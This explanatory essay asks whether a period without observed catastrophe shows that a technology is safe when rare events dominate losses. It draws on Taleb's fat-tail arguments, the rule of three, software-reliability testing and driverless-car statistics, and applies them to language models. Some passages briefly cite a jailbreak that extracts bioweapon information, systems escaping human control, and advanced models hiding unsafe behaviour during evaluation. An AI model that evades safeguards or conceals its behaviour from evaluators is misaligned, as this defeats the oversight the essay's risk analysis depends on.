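# Absence of observed harm as evidence of safety when rare events dominate the losses

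## The argument that a clean record proves little

A clean record is a period of use in which nobody has observed the harm in question. People often take it as evidence that a technology is safe, and for many everyday risks it is good evidence. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who became a professor of risk engineering at New York University, has argued since the 2000s that it is poor evidence wherever a few rare events make up most of the total loss. His argument now applies to large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because hundreds of millions of people use them and they have caused no known catastrophe, meaning a single event whose loss outweighs all the ordinary losses on record. The usual examples are a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help and large-scale damage by systems that have escaped human control.

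### The claim about deployed models

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal makes a fairly careful case for the reassuring view. Its two authors, who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, find "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, whatever exactly that means" in commercially released models under reasonable safeguards. (Misalignment usually means behaviour that departs from what a system's makers or users want.) They write that every high-profile incident involved models in training or in tests built to push them to their limits, much as test pilots push a prototype aircraft. They still expect governments and criminals to misuse these tools, and they think software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

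People who argue this way treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. Hardly anyone defends the first, that deployed models have done no harm at all, since chatbots have given bad advice and made up damaging stories about real people. The second, that they have caused no catastrophe, is true as far as anyone knows, but a dangerous system can also go years without causing one. The third, which the essay makes, is that released models show no sign of one possible cause of a catastrophe. It is potentially the most informative, because causes should appear more often than the disasters they occasionally produce.

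A search that finds nothing is informative only if people have looked in the right places and know what they are looking for. The essay calls misalignment an incoherent concept because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys instructions. This weakens the essay's own argument, since if the concept is incoherent, searchers cannot say what a sign of misalignment would look like. The essay's finding also does not address misuse, as its authors plainly accept, because a perfectly obedient model could help cause a catastrophe. Whether the incidents of 2026 count as signs of the causes is a separate dispute.

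### Thin tails and fat tails

Taleb's argument depends on how losses are spread between small events and large ones. The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the large, rare values lie. In a thin-tailed distribution no single event can noticeably change the total, while in a fat-tailed one a single event can exceed all the others together. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay from the banking crisis, illustrates the difference with body weight and wealth. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes the total weight. Someone who weighs 600 kilograms adds less than one per cent if the 1,000 are adults who average 70 kilograms. Adding Bill Gates multiplies the sample's total wealth by a factor that Taleb puts above 100,000. The sample would have to be very poor for the factor to be that high, but even with 1,000 people worth $100,000 each,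 a fortune of $50 billion multiplies the total by about 500, which still supports his argument.

The difference shows in how extreme totals come about. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) compares the probability that two independent draws each exceed some large value with the probability that one draw exceeds twice that value. On a bell curve, a draw more than three standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average has a probability of 0.00135, so two such draws have a probability of about 1.8 in a million. A single draw more than six standard deviations above the average has a probability of about one in a billion, which makes the pair about 1,800 times as likely.

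In Taleb's illustrative table of wealth, one person in 4,000 has more than $8 million and one in 16,000 has more than $16 million. The chance that two people picked at random both have more than $8 million is one in 16 million, so picking one person with more than $16 million is 1,000 times likelier. Similarly, when losses are fat-tailed, the first bad episode on record may be the disaster, whereas a thin-tailed disaster builds up from many bad episodes, which leaves time to notice them.

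The book also has a version with aeroplanes, which Taleb credits to the economist Russ Roberts. An ordinary crash kills between 100 and 400 people, and the sensible response is to count crashes and make them rarer. The thought experiment supposes a type of crash that kills everyone who has ever flown. Counting is no use for such crashes, and Taleb advises reducing the damage one of them could do. He admits that the thought experiment is a bit weird, but says something similar has happened to banks. By his account, the large American banks lost more in the early 1980s than they had earned in their entire history.

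### The turkey and the chicken

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day confirms to what Taleb calls the bird's "statistical department" that the human race cares about its welfare. On day 1,001 the turkey is killed. The evening before, its safety record is at its longest and, on a naive reading, its confidence is at its highest. Taleb applied the story to finance. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime loans because "30 years of history show that the trade is safe", an argument the friend found unassailable.

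Taleb's turkey derives from a chicken in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds the chicken every day of its life and at last wrings its neck. Russell used the example to illustrate the general problem of induction, the question of what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Taleb's version also considers the harm from being wrong. A turkey that predicts breakfast every morning is right on 1,000 days out of 1,001, or 99.9 per cent of the time, but the one error harms it more than all the breakfasts benefited it.

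The turkey story doesn't quite fit an argument about rare events, though. A clean record can mislead in two ways. The process may be stable but the record too short to include its rare event, or the process may change or follow a plan that the data do not reveal. The turkey's case is the second kind. The farmer does not decide at random each morning whether to kill it, so more days of feeding would not have helped the turkey predict its slaughter, but the farm's order book would have. Taleb partly concedes this when he discusses black swans, his name for consequential events that fall outside what an observer expects. He notes that the same event is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. The story therefore supports finding out how the farm works at least as much as it supports distrusting records.

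### The masquerade problem

The statistical core of the argument is what Taleb calls the masquerade problem. We observe only the events a distribution produces, not the distribution itself. A fat-tailed process can produce only small events for a long time and so look thin-tailed, but a thin-tailed process will not, in practice, produce an event large enough to make it look fat-tailed. One event 20 standard deviations from the average is therefore enough to reject thin tails. A bell curve gives even that event a probability above zero, but a wrong model is a far more believable explanation. A long run without extreme events cannot rule out fat tails unless, Taleb adds, we understand the process very well.

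His market examples show how unevenly data can inform estimates of risk. On 12 August 2019 Argentina's stock market fell so far that a single day's data implied a fatter tail than all the earlier data had. Revising the estimate towards a thinner tail would take a very long time. *The Fourth Quadrant* gives a more extreme example, a derivatives portfolio exposed to British interest rates between 1988 and 2008. Close to 99 per cent of its variation over those 20 years came on the day the European Monetary System collapsed. An analyst who had stopped collecting data the day before would have missed nearly all of the variation, despite having years of data.

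A simple calculation shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose one process costs exactly $1 every day, while another costs $1 on most days but has a one in 10,000 chance each day of costing $1 million. (Real fat-tailed processes have no fixed largest loss, so this is a simplification.) The probability that the second process costs only $1 a day for 1,000 days is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 per cent, and in that case the two records are identical. Yet the first process costs $1 a day on average and the second about $101, of which $100 comes from a loss that has not yet occurred. (Taleb calls an average that counts unseen losses the shadow mean.) A single million-dollar day would identify the second process, but 1,000 days without one are only slight evidence for the first.

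Taleb observes in the 2008 essay that most histories of processes prone to black swans contain no black swan. Many dangerous processes therefore look safe, because a clean record is the normal result whether or not the danger is there.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

Taleb argues from the masquerade problem that under fat tails "the difference between absence of evidence and evidence of absence becomes larger", the eighth consequence in his list. Absence of evidence means that nobody has seen the harm, while evidence of absence is a positive reason to think there is none. Under thin tails, a harm-free record of moderate length is enough to provide that reason. Under fat tails, the record may need to be vastly longer. Taleb estimates that about 30 observations give the average of a bell curve to a certain precision, but that the same precision takes at least a hundred billion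 observations for the distribution behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land.

Taleb used this reasoning to dispute the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that violence has declined. He holds that a fall in war deaths over a year or a decade does not establish that the world has become more peaceful, because war deaths are fat-tailed and the next war could outweigh the rest of the data. A single observation might, however, be enough to show rigorously that violence has risen.

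A clean record limits the *frequency* of an event equally well whatever the size of the loss. If the rare loss in the toy example were $100 instead of $1 million, the observer would learn just as much from 1,000 quiet days about how often it occurs. The remaining uncertainty would matter less, though, because the average daily cost would be $1.01 instead of $101. Taleb makes the same distinction in his book, noting that a growing sample is guaranteed to come to reflect the true probabilities, whatever the shape of the distribution, but that this guarantee does not extend to averages. So his argument allows that one can learn a good deal about frequency from a record. But under fat tails, events too rare for the record to rule out may still account for most of the expected loss.

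In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, prompted by the public debate on AI risk, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) writes that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the toy example, the $1 million loss would have to be 10,000 times rarer than the $100 loss to be as safe to ignore.

### From markets to language models

Taleb's cases are mostly markets, wars, epidemics and crops. He came closest to a rule for new technologies in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), written with Read and three others. They wrote that a lack of observed harm does not show an absence of hidden risks. Surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, for example, does not show that the game is safe. One needs a very large sample to claim that a small risk of ruin is absent, but a single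 case is enough to refute that claim.

Taleb and colleagues argue that the argument applies with full force only where one failure can spread through a whole system. Without that limit, it would seem to condemn every technology, since any that has not yet caused a catastrophe still might. They would put severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants, but not on nuclear power in small amounts, whose harms stay local. The thing to look for is interdependence, where harm to one person raises the chance of the same harm to others, as with infection but not drowning.

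Defenders of genetically modified crops answer that geneticists understand what they are changing. The paper replies that to analyse a roulette table, one asks a probabilist and not a carpenter. This analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a carpenter who has taken the wheel apart may know that one of its pockets is blocked, and a probabilist who doesn't know this will calculate the wrong odds.

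Other writers have adapted the argument to AI. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, uses "black swan" for a rare but catastrophic failure. Users give a deployed model far more inputs than its testers did, so a failure may appear only after release. The paper's example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, which extracts information about bioweapons. The paper concludes that nobody can show that every system in a large population will always behave safely, and instead seeks arrangements in which other AI systems keep a failing one in check. The larger number of inputs also partly favours the clean record. If deployment tries so many more inputs than testing, years of deployment without disaster are a more thorough test than any done before release, although the next years of use may try still more inputs.

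Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" under fat-tailed risk. He cites Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo for the claim that good average performance can conceal rare, severe failures, so a success rate of 99.9 per cent, which would please most AI researchers, could still leave a catastrophe in the remaining 0.1 per cent. He also raises a problem that the toy example lacks. Advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, in which case a record without observed harm would not be a fair sample of what they do.

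*Position* (2025), a paper that urges AI safety researchers to adopt Taleb's idea of antifragility (gaining from shocks), goes further and calls black swan events inevitable in complex AI systems. It defines such an event as a large gap between how well a plan scores in a system's model of the world and how well it does in the real world. The turkey fits this definition, but the definition requires neither rarity nor a fat tail. The masquerade problem also doesn't support calling these events inevitable, because it shows only that quiet days cannot rule out an event, not that the event will happen.

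No one has measured the tail of AI losses either, because the record contains no catastrophe. The tail may be fat because, here too, losses can be interdependent. A wrong answer in one conversation usually harms only one user, and losses of that kind may well be thin-tailed. But a flaw shared by millions of copies of a model, or help with a pathogen that spreads, would harm many more people. Taleb's argument therefore hardly applies to ordinary chatbot errors, which a long record can reveal.

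### The argument in premises

The full argument, applied to language models, has six premises. The right-hand column shows how to check the facts each one depends on.

| | Step | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The losses in question are fat-tailed: one catastrophe could exceed all ordinary losses together. | Allowing for losses larger than any on record |
| 2 | Use so far is too limited to exclude every rate of catastrophe that would matter. | Turning zero catastrophes into a bound on their frequency |
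| 3 | The harm, or its causes, could have been present without showing up in the record. | Checking whether the record could have shown the harm |
| 4 | Coming systems and uses differ from those that produced the record. | Checking whether the record applies to newer systems |
| 5 | The clean record is therefore almost as probable if the systems are dangerous as if they are safe. | Weighing the record against rival hypotheses |
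| 6 | Neither knowledge of how the systems work nor any test of them supplies the assurance that the record lacks. | When knowledge of how a system works can replace a track record; Estimating rare language-model failures before they occur; What capability tests and model internals add |
| | Conclusion: the absence of a catastrophe so far gives little reason to believe that language models are safe from one. | |

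Premises 1, 2 and 5 come from Taleb in their general form, and the other writers apply them to AI. Taleb makes an exception for well-understood processes. Premise 6 is that language models do not qualify for this exception, which his statistics cannot show. He only touches on premises 3 and 4, when he remarks that those whom a black swan destroys are not around to discuss it and calls it generous to assume that the past represents the future.

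A record may be too short, may have been unable to show the harm, or may describe superseded systems. Any one of these defects, if serious enough, invalidates the inference from the record to safety, so a defender of the record has to answer all three. The critic's argument is easier to challenge at premise 6, because a single well-founded limit on what the systems can do would give grounds for confidence even if the record were a day old. Someone could also accept premises 1 to 5 and still think language models safe for some reason other than the absence of harm so far.

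## Turning zero catastrophes into a bound on their frequency

According to Premise 2, people have not yet used language models enough to rule out every rate of catastrophe that would matter. We can check this even if no catastrophe has occurred, because a record with none still gives an upper limit on how often they happen, provided we know the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, counted in a stated unit such as flights, patients or conversations.

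### The rule of three

Suppose that each exposure has the same unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that exposures are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. One exposure passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n exposures in a row pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a long clean record a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance of staying clean. The highest p that escapes rejection is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, so the bound is

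p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 1,000 clean exposures this comes to 0.00299, or about one in 334.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which is why statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 30 exposures it gives 10 per cent, close to the exact figure of 9.5 per cent, but for four it gives 75 per cent when the exact figure is 53 per cent, so very short records require the full formula.

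James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised the rule among doctors with their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and says its origin is unknown. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death has excluded only death rates above 3 per cent.

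The bound means that if p were higher than 3/n, a record with no catastrophes would occur at most one time in 20. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent probability of lying below 3/n. Nor is it an estimate of p, whose true value may be zero. The drug-safety review warns against treating the bound as an estimate. Regulators want companies to use the rule for side effects that appeared in no trial and that doctors reported only later, and the result can make a side effect look more common than it is.

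### From a bound to a forecast

Anyone deciding whether to go on using a technology wants to know how likely the next stretch of use is to be clean as well. Bayesian statistics answers this directly, but it needs a prior, a statement of how probable each value of p seemed before the record began. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean exposures, each value of p keeps a weight in proportion to (1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of m further clean exposures, (1 − p)^m, over these weights means dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1). The result is

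chance of m more clean exposures = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Taleb's turkey has been fed for 1,000 days. By this formula, its chance of surviving the next day is 1,001 in 1,002, or 99.9 per cent. Its chance of surviving another 1,000 days, a period as long as the record itself, is 1,001 in 2,001, or almost exactly one half.

The figure of one half, however, depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, raises the chance of a second clean period from 50 to about 71 per cent. An observer who gives even odds that the harm is impossible, and spreads the other half of the probability uniformly over all possible rates, ends up 99.95 per cent sure of another 1,000 clean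 exposures. Very little of that confidence is justified, because the uniform half put almost all its weight on high rates, which the record quickly ruled out, and hardly any on the low rates that ought to worry this observer.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defended this requirement as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

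They doubted that anyone could show that software met it. They calculated that, for an observer with no prior beliefs, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing, which is the formula above in continuous time. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs shorten the wait, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In another of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000 has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

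Testing many copies at once saves time, but rarely enough to confirm a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli calculated the time required in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. One copy would need over a million years of testing to produce a single expected failure. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies. Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that seldom receives an input but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough.

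Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, seems inconsistent about statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends it at the most demanding safety level, while another part acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

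### Driverless cars

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, considers how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no worse. By the rule of three, they would need to drive three divided by the human rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. More common harms are much easier to bound. To show that it is no worse than human drivers on reported injuries, the same fleet would need 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months.

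Those figures assume no deaths. Once deaths occur, the fleet needs about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. It needs 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to show reliably that it is 20 per cent safer than human drivers.

In December 2025 the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly on a mailing list for safety engineers and asked why it assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, the co-author of the 1993 paper, replied that Jones had changed the question. Kalra and Paddock ask whether a car is safe enough to allow into mass use, not whether cars already in mass use have turned out to be safe (Strigini, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator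 who certifies a new type must judge whether the new type will kill many passengers before engineers fix its defects.

Language models are closer to Jones's case than to Kalra and Paddock's because the public already uses them on a vast scale, so evidence about the current models has accumulated quickly. The regulator's question remains for the next model, and whether an old record can be used to answer it depends on how much has changed.

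Strigini also accepts that the calculation's main assumption, that neither the system nor its use changes, is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is plainly too optimistic.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the answer depends so heavily on the prior, an assessor could skew it by choosing a prior that unduly favours the claim. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this by having the assessor state only beliefs that evidence can support, then using whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claim.

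Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to the 275 million miles. In their example, a manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and, before any road test, is 90 per cent confident that it has built one. The least favourable prior assigns the other 10 per cent to a car only just worse than a human driver. A car that meets the goal has about a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the worse car has about a 47 per cent chance. Driving that far without a death therefore raises the odds that the car meets the goal from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, or 95 per cent.

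So 69 million miles are enough for this manufacturer. One that starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million, well above the classical figure. Neither manufacturer can support a claim stronger than the original goal, however many miles it drives without a catastrophe, because the stated beliefs give no reason to favour one.

Evidence from outside road driving has to justify the reduction of some 200 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Five years later, Strigini wrote that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". A clean record is therefore most useful to people who already have good independent reasons to trust the system, and a defender of language models who wants to rely on a shorter record has to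 provide such reasons.

More recently, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined the quality of driverless-car records in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor has to guess which failure occurred. They show mathematically that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. This is a warning about method, based on constructed examples rather than data from any fleet on the road.

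### What to count for a language model

The mile is a natural unit of exposure for cars, but language models have no equivalent. The table applies the exact bound to four candidate units. The first three totals are invented round numbers, and the fourth is based on the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Unit | Clean exposures | 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe |
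|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion |
| User | 1 billion | 3 in a billion |
| Model | 50 | about 6 per cent |
| Year | 4 | about 53 per cent |

The top and bottom rows of the table describe the same history, though a defender of the record will naturally quote the top row and a critic the bottom one. If people held the trillion conversations at a steady 250 billion a year, a rate of three in a trillion allows 0.75 catastrophes a year. Three divided by four years is also 0.75, and an average of 0.75 gives the table's 53 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. Fifty models in four years is 12.5 a year, and three in 50 of those is again 0.75. Users are harder to convert to a yearly rate because most of next year's users will be the same people as this year's.

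The forecast therefore depends on the ratio of future use to past use. After n exposures without a catastrophe, the record is compatible with an average of up to 3m/n catastrophes in the next m exposures. If use is steady, four clean years give a bound of 0.75 catastrophes for the fifth. If use doubles every year, next year's use roughly equals all earlier use combined (16 against 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15), so the bound for next year is about three catastrophes. The next table shows how the forecast for a fifth year depends on growth over the first four, with the estimate from a uniform prior in the last column.

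| Growth in use each year | Fifth year's use as a multiple of all past use | Upper bound on expected catastrophes | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 50 per cent | 0.62 | 1.9 | 62% |
| Doubling | 1.07 | 3.2 | 48% |
| Tripling | 2.03 | 6.1 | 33% |

The third column gives only the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, and the true rate could be zero. But if use keeps doubling every year, the bound for the coming year never falls much below three catastrophes, because each year's use matches all earlier use combined. The bound for the eleventh year, after ten years without a catastrophe, would be about the same as the bound for the fifth year after four.

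The evidence needed also depends on whether the standard is set per year or per conversation. Suppose people would accept one catastrophe in 1,000 years. At steady use, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher takes 3,000 years without a catastrophe, or 750 trillion conversations at the assumed pace. Ten times as much use would not shorten the wait, because evidence would arrive ten times faster but each year would also bring ten times as many chances of a catastrophe. Adding cars does help a driverless fleet show sooner that it meets its standard, because that standard is human drivers' rate of harm per mile. Someone who weighs the risk of language models against their benefits, which presumably also grow with use, could set a standard per conversation, and more use would then shorten the wait. For a catastrophe that could harm people who never use a chatbot, a standard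 per year seems more natural.

Most conversations, such as a request for a recipe, could not cause a catastrophe. If only one conversation in a million involves somebody who wants to do mass harm, the trillion conversations include only a million relevant exposures, and the bound becomes three catastrophes per million such conversations. The forecast stays the same as long as the share of dangerous conversations stays constant, but it worsens if dangerous uses grow faster than ordinary ones.

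### Whether conversations are independent

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is valid only if the exposures are independent, and conversations with one model probably are not. Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, so all copies share the same flaws. Users also imitate each other, so a jailbreak that nobody has tried on Monday may be in thousands of conversations by Friday if someone publishes it.

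Suppose conversations come in batches of 1,000 so alike that either all of them fail or none does. A million clean conversations then amount to only 1,000 independent trials, which lowers n and raises the bound on the failure rate from three in a million to three in 1,000. The forecast for an equal period of use is still up to three disastrous episodes, because the number of independent trials shrinks in the same proportion for past and future use, but each episode could now involve 1,000 failures. The forecast gets worse if growth comes from new kinds of use, because the number of independent trials then grows faster than the number of conversations.

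At the extreme, the outcomes of all conversations with a model are perfectly correlated, and n is the number of models. That is surely too pessimistic, because a billion varied conversations test more than one thing. The right n is somewhere between the number of models and the number of conversations, but we cannot tell from a record without failures how strongly failures cluster.

Research on other software suggests that we should be wary of assuming independent tests. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines a nuclear plant's protection system and finds that this assumption can make assessments "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test without failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated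 Tests* (2022) finds that the assumption sometimes makes little or no difference and sometimes far too much to ignore. It also reports that a system with no failures can justify less confidence than one that has failed. A plausible explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may be a sign that the outcomes are strongly linked, in which case each further success adds very little evidence.

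## Allowing for losses larger than any on record

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a catastrophe happens, but not on how large it is. If premise 1 is true and one catastrophe could exceed all the ordinary losses combined, the average loss could be high even when the bound on frequency is very low.

### A clean year from a losing strategy

Suppose a trading strategy gains $1 on most days but has a one in 500 chance each day of losing $1,000. The gains average just under $1 a day and the losses $2, so the strategy loses about $1 a day on average. The probability of going a year of 250 trading days without the large loss is 0.998 to the power of 250, or 61 per cent. Most traders who try the strategy for a year will therefore report a profit every day.

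After such a year, the rule of three puts the chance of the large loss below about 1.2 per cent a day. Losses could therefore average up to $12 a day if the large loss is $1,000, or $1,200 a day if it is $100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the strategy at least breaks even, a trader would need about 12 clean years in the first case and 1,200 in the second. If nobody knows how large the loss could be, no number of clean years is enough. But if a contract capped the loss at $80, one clean year would be enough, because even at 1.2 per cent a day the losses would average $0.96 against gains of $0.99.

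Taleb thinks banks work like this strategy, in that they seem to make large profits outside a crisis but occasionally lose everything and more. Besides the losses of the early 1980s, he cites those of the American savings and loan industry in 1991 and of the whole banking system in 2008–09, and says each exceeded or wiped out all earlier profits. He gives no figures for these claims.

He also says that the funds that collapsed in 2008–09 were those with impeccable records, and cites data that the mathematician Raphael Douady gave him privately. Douady's chart compares hedge funds' losses in the crisis with their earlier Sharpe ratios. A fund's Sharpe ratio is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, so steady profits give a high ratio. High ratios did not predict small losses and, if anything, weakly predicted large ones. Part of this may be an artefact, because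 the chart also measures the losses in standard deviations. If those standard deviations were calculated from the years before the crisis, a calm record makes both the ratio and the later loss look larger.

A correct forecast of the average can still lead to a large loss. Taleb describes a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is how far the market moves. In a week when the market moves one unit on five days and stays still on two, the holder gains 2. In a week when it stays still for six days and moves five units on the seventh, the holder loses 18. The average daily movement is 0.71 units in both weeks, so someone who forecast it perfectly would still not know whether to buy the contract.

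### How much of the average a record leaves out

The worst flood on record exceeded every earlier one, so a levee designed only for the previous record would have been too low. An engineer who treats the current record as the worst possible flood repeats that mistake. Taleb credits the Roman poet Lucretius with observing that people take the largest thing they have seen for the largest there is. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) points out that the Dutch avoid this mistake by building dykes for sea levels beyond the historical extremes.

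How much a record leaves out depends on the tail exponent, α, which measures how fast the probability of exceeding a given loss falls as that loss increases. The lower α is, the fatter the tail. In a Pareto distribution, the simplest fat-tailed one, no loss is smaller than some value L, and the probability that a loss exceeds x is (L/x)^α. Taleb's illustrative table of wealth has an α of 2, because doubling the threshold from $8 million to $16 million divides the number of people above it by four.

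If α is above 1, the average loss is αL/(α − 1). At 1 or below, the average is infinite. Losses above some size K contribute αL^α K^(1−α)/(α − 1) to the average, and dividing this by the whole gives

share of the average from losses above K = (K/L)^(1−α)

The largest of n losses is typically about the size that one loss in n exceeds. Setting (L/K)^α equal to 1/n gives K = L × n^(1/α), and substituting this into the first formula gives

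hidden share = n^(−(α−1)/α)

| α | Typical largest of 1,000 losses, as a multiple of the smallest possible | Hidden share after 1,000 losses | Hidden share after 1 million losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 720 | 72% | 52% |
| 1.15 | 406 | 41% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 32 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 0.01% |

The 80/20 distribution of land has an α of about 1.15. If losses have the same α, those larger than any on a typical record of 1,000 losses account for 41 per cent of the average loss. The record would need about two million billion losses to bring that share down to 1 per cent, compared with a thousand if α were 3.

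The chance that the next loss exceeds all n earlier ones is about one in n, whatever the value of α. But a loss that breaks the record is on average α/(α − 1) times as large as the old record, which is 7.7 times when α is 1.15 and 1.5 times when α is 3. For American share indices, Taleb calculates that relying on past data alone understates the extreme part of the tail by a factor of between 5 and 70.

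### Estimating the average through the tail

Waiting for the average to settle is rarely practical. Taleb's table gives the number of observations needed to match the precision of 30 on a bell curve, and these are some of its rows:

| Tail exponent | Both tails equally fat | One fat tail only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (bell curve) | 30 | 30 |
| 7/4 | 75 | 79 |
| 3/2 | 567 | 737 |
| 5/4 | 574,634 | 1.88 million |
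| 9/8 | 6 trillion | 186 trillion |
| 1 | no number is enough | |

The row for 9/8 is the closest to the 80/20 distribution, and its figure, in the trillions, is far larger than the hundred billion in Taleb's text. The exponents in this table are for stable distributions, where an exponent of 2 gives the bell curve. A Pareto distribution with an α of 2 is still fat-tailed, so its row in the earlier table does not correspond to the first row here.

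The numbers grow so quickly because the error in the average shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/α). Halving the error takes four times as much data for a bell curve, but 512 times as much when α is 9/8.

Taleb instead estimates α and calculates the average from it, a method he calls plug-in estimation. For a Pareto distribution, the standard estimate of α is n divided by the sum of ln(x/L) over all the losses x. Taking logarithms prevents one very large loss from dominating the result, since a loss 1,000 times larger than another adds only 6.9 more to the sum. Putting the estimated α into the formula αL/(α − 1) gives an estimate of the shadow mean, which includes unseen losses. In Taleb's simulations with an α of 1.2, matching this accuracy with the ordinary sample average would take about ten million times more data.

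The plug-in estimate is still rough. If the true α is 1.2, the average loss is six times L. With 100 losses, estimates of α are typically off by about 0.12. An estimate of 1.32 gives an average of 4.1 times L, and an estimate of 1.08 gives 13.5 times L. Errors towards a fatter tail change the average more than errors towards a thinner one, so uncertainty about α raises the expected loss.

The method also assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data. In *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, an Edge essay, Taleb wrote that we would never be able to determine how fat the tails of economic data were. A single day, the crash of 1987, accounted for 80 per cent of one standard measure of tail fatness in American shares. In later work, he considers α much easier to estimate than that measure. Either way, the method needs some large losses to work with, which a clean record doesn't contain.

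### The dispute over the decline of war

War has caused large losses in the past, and the dispute over whether it has declined shows what the method can do. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence has declined, partly on the evidence of the "long peace", the period since 1945 in which the great powers have not fought each other directly.

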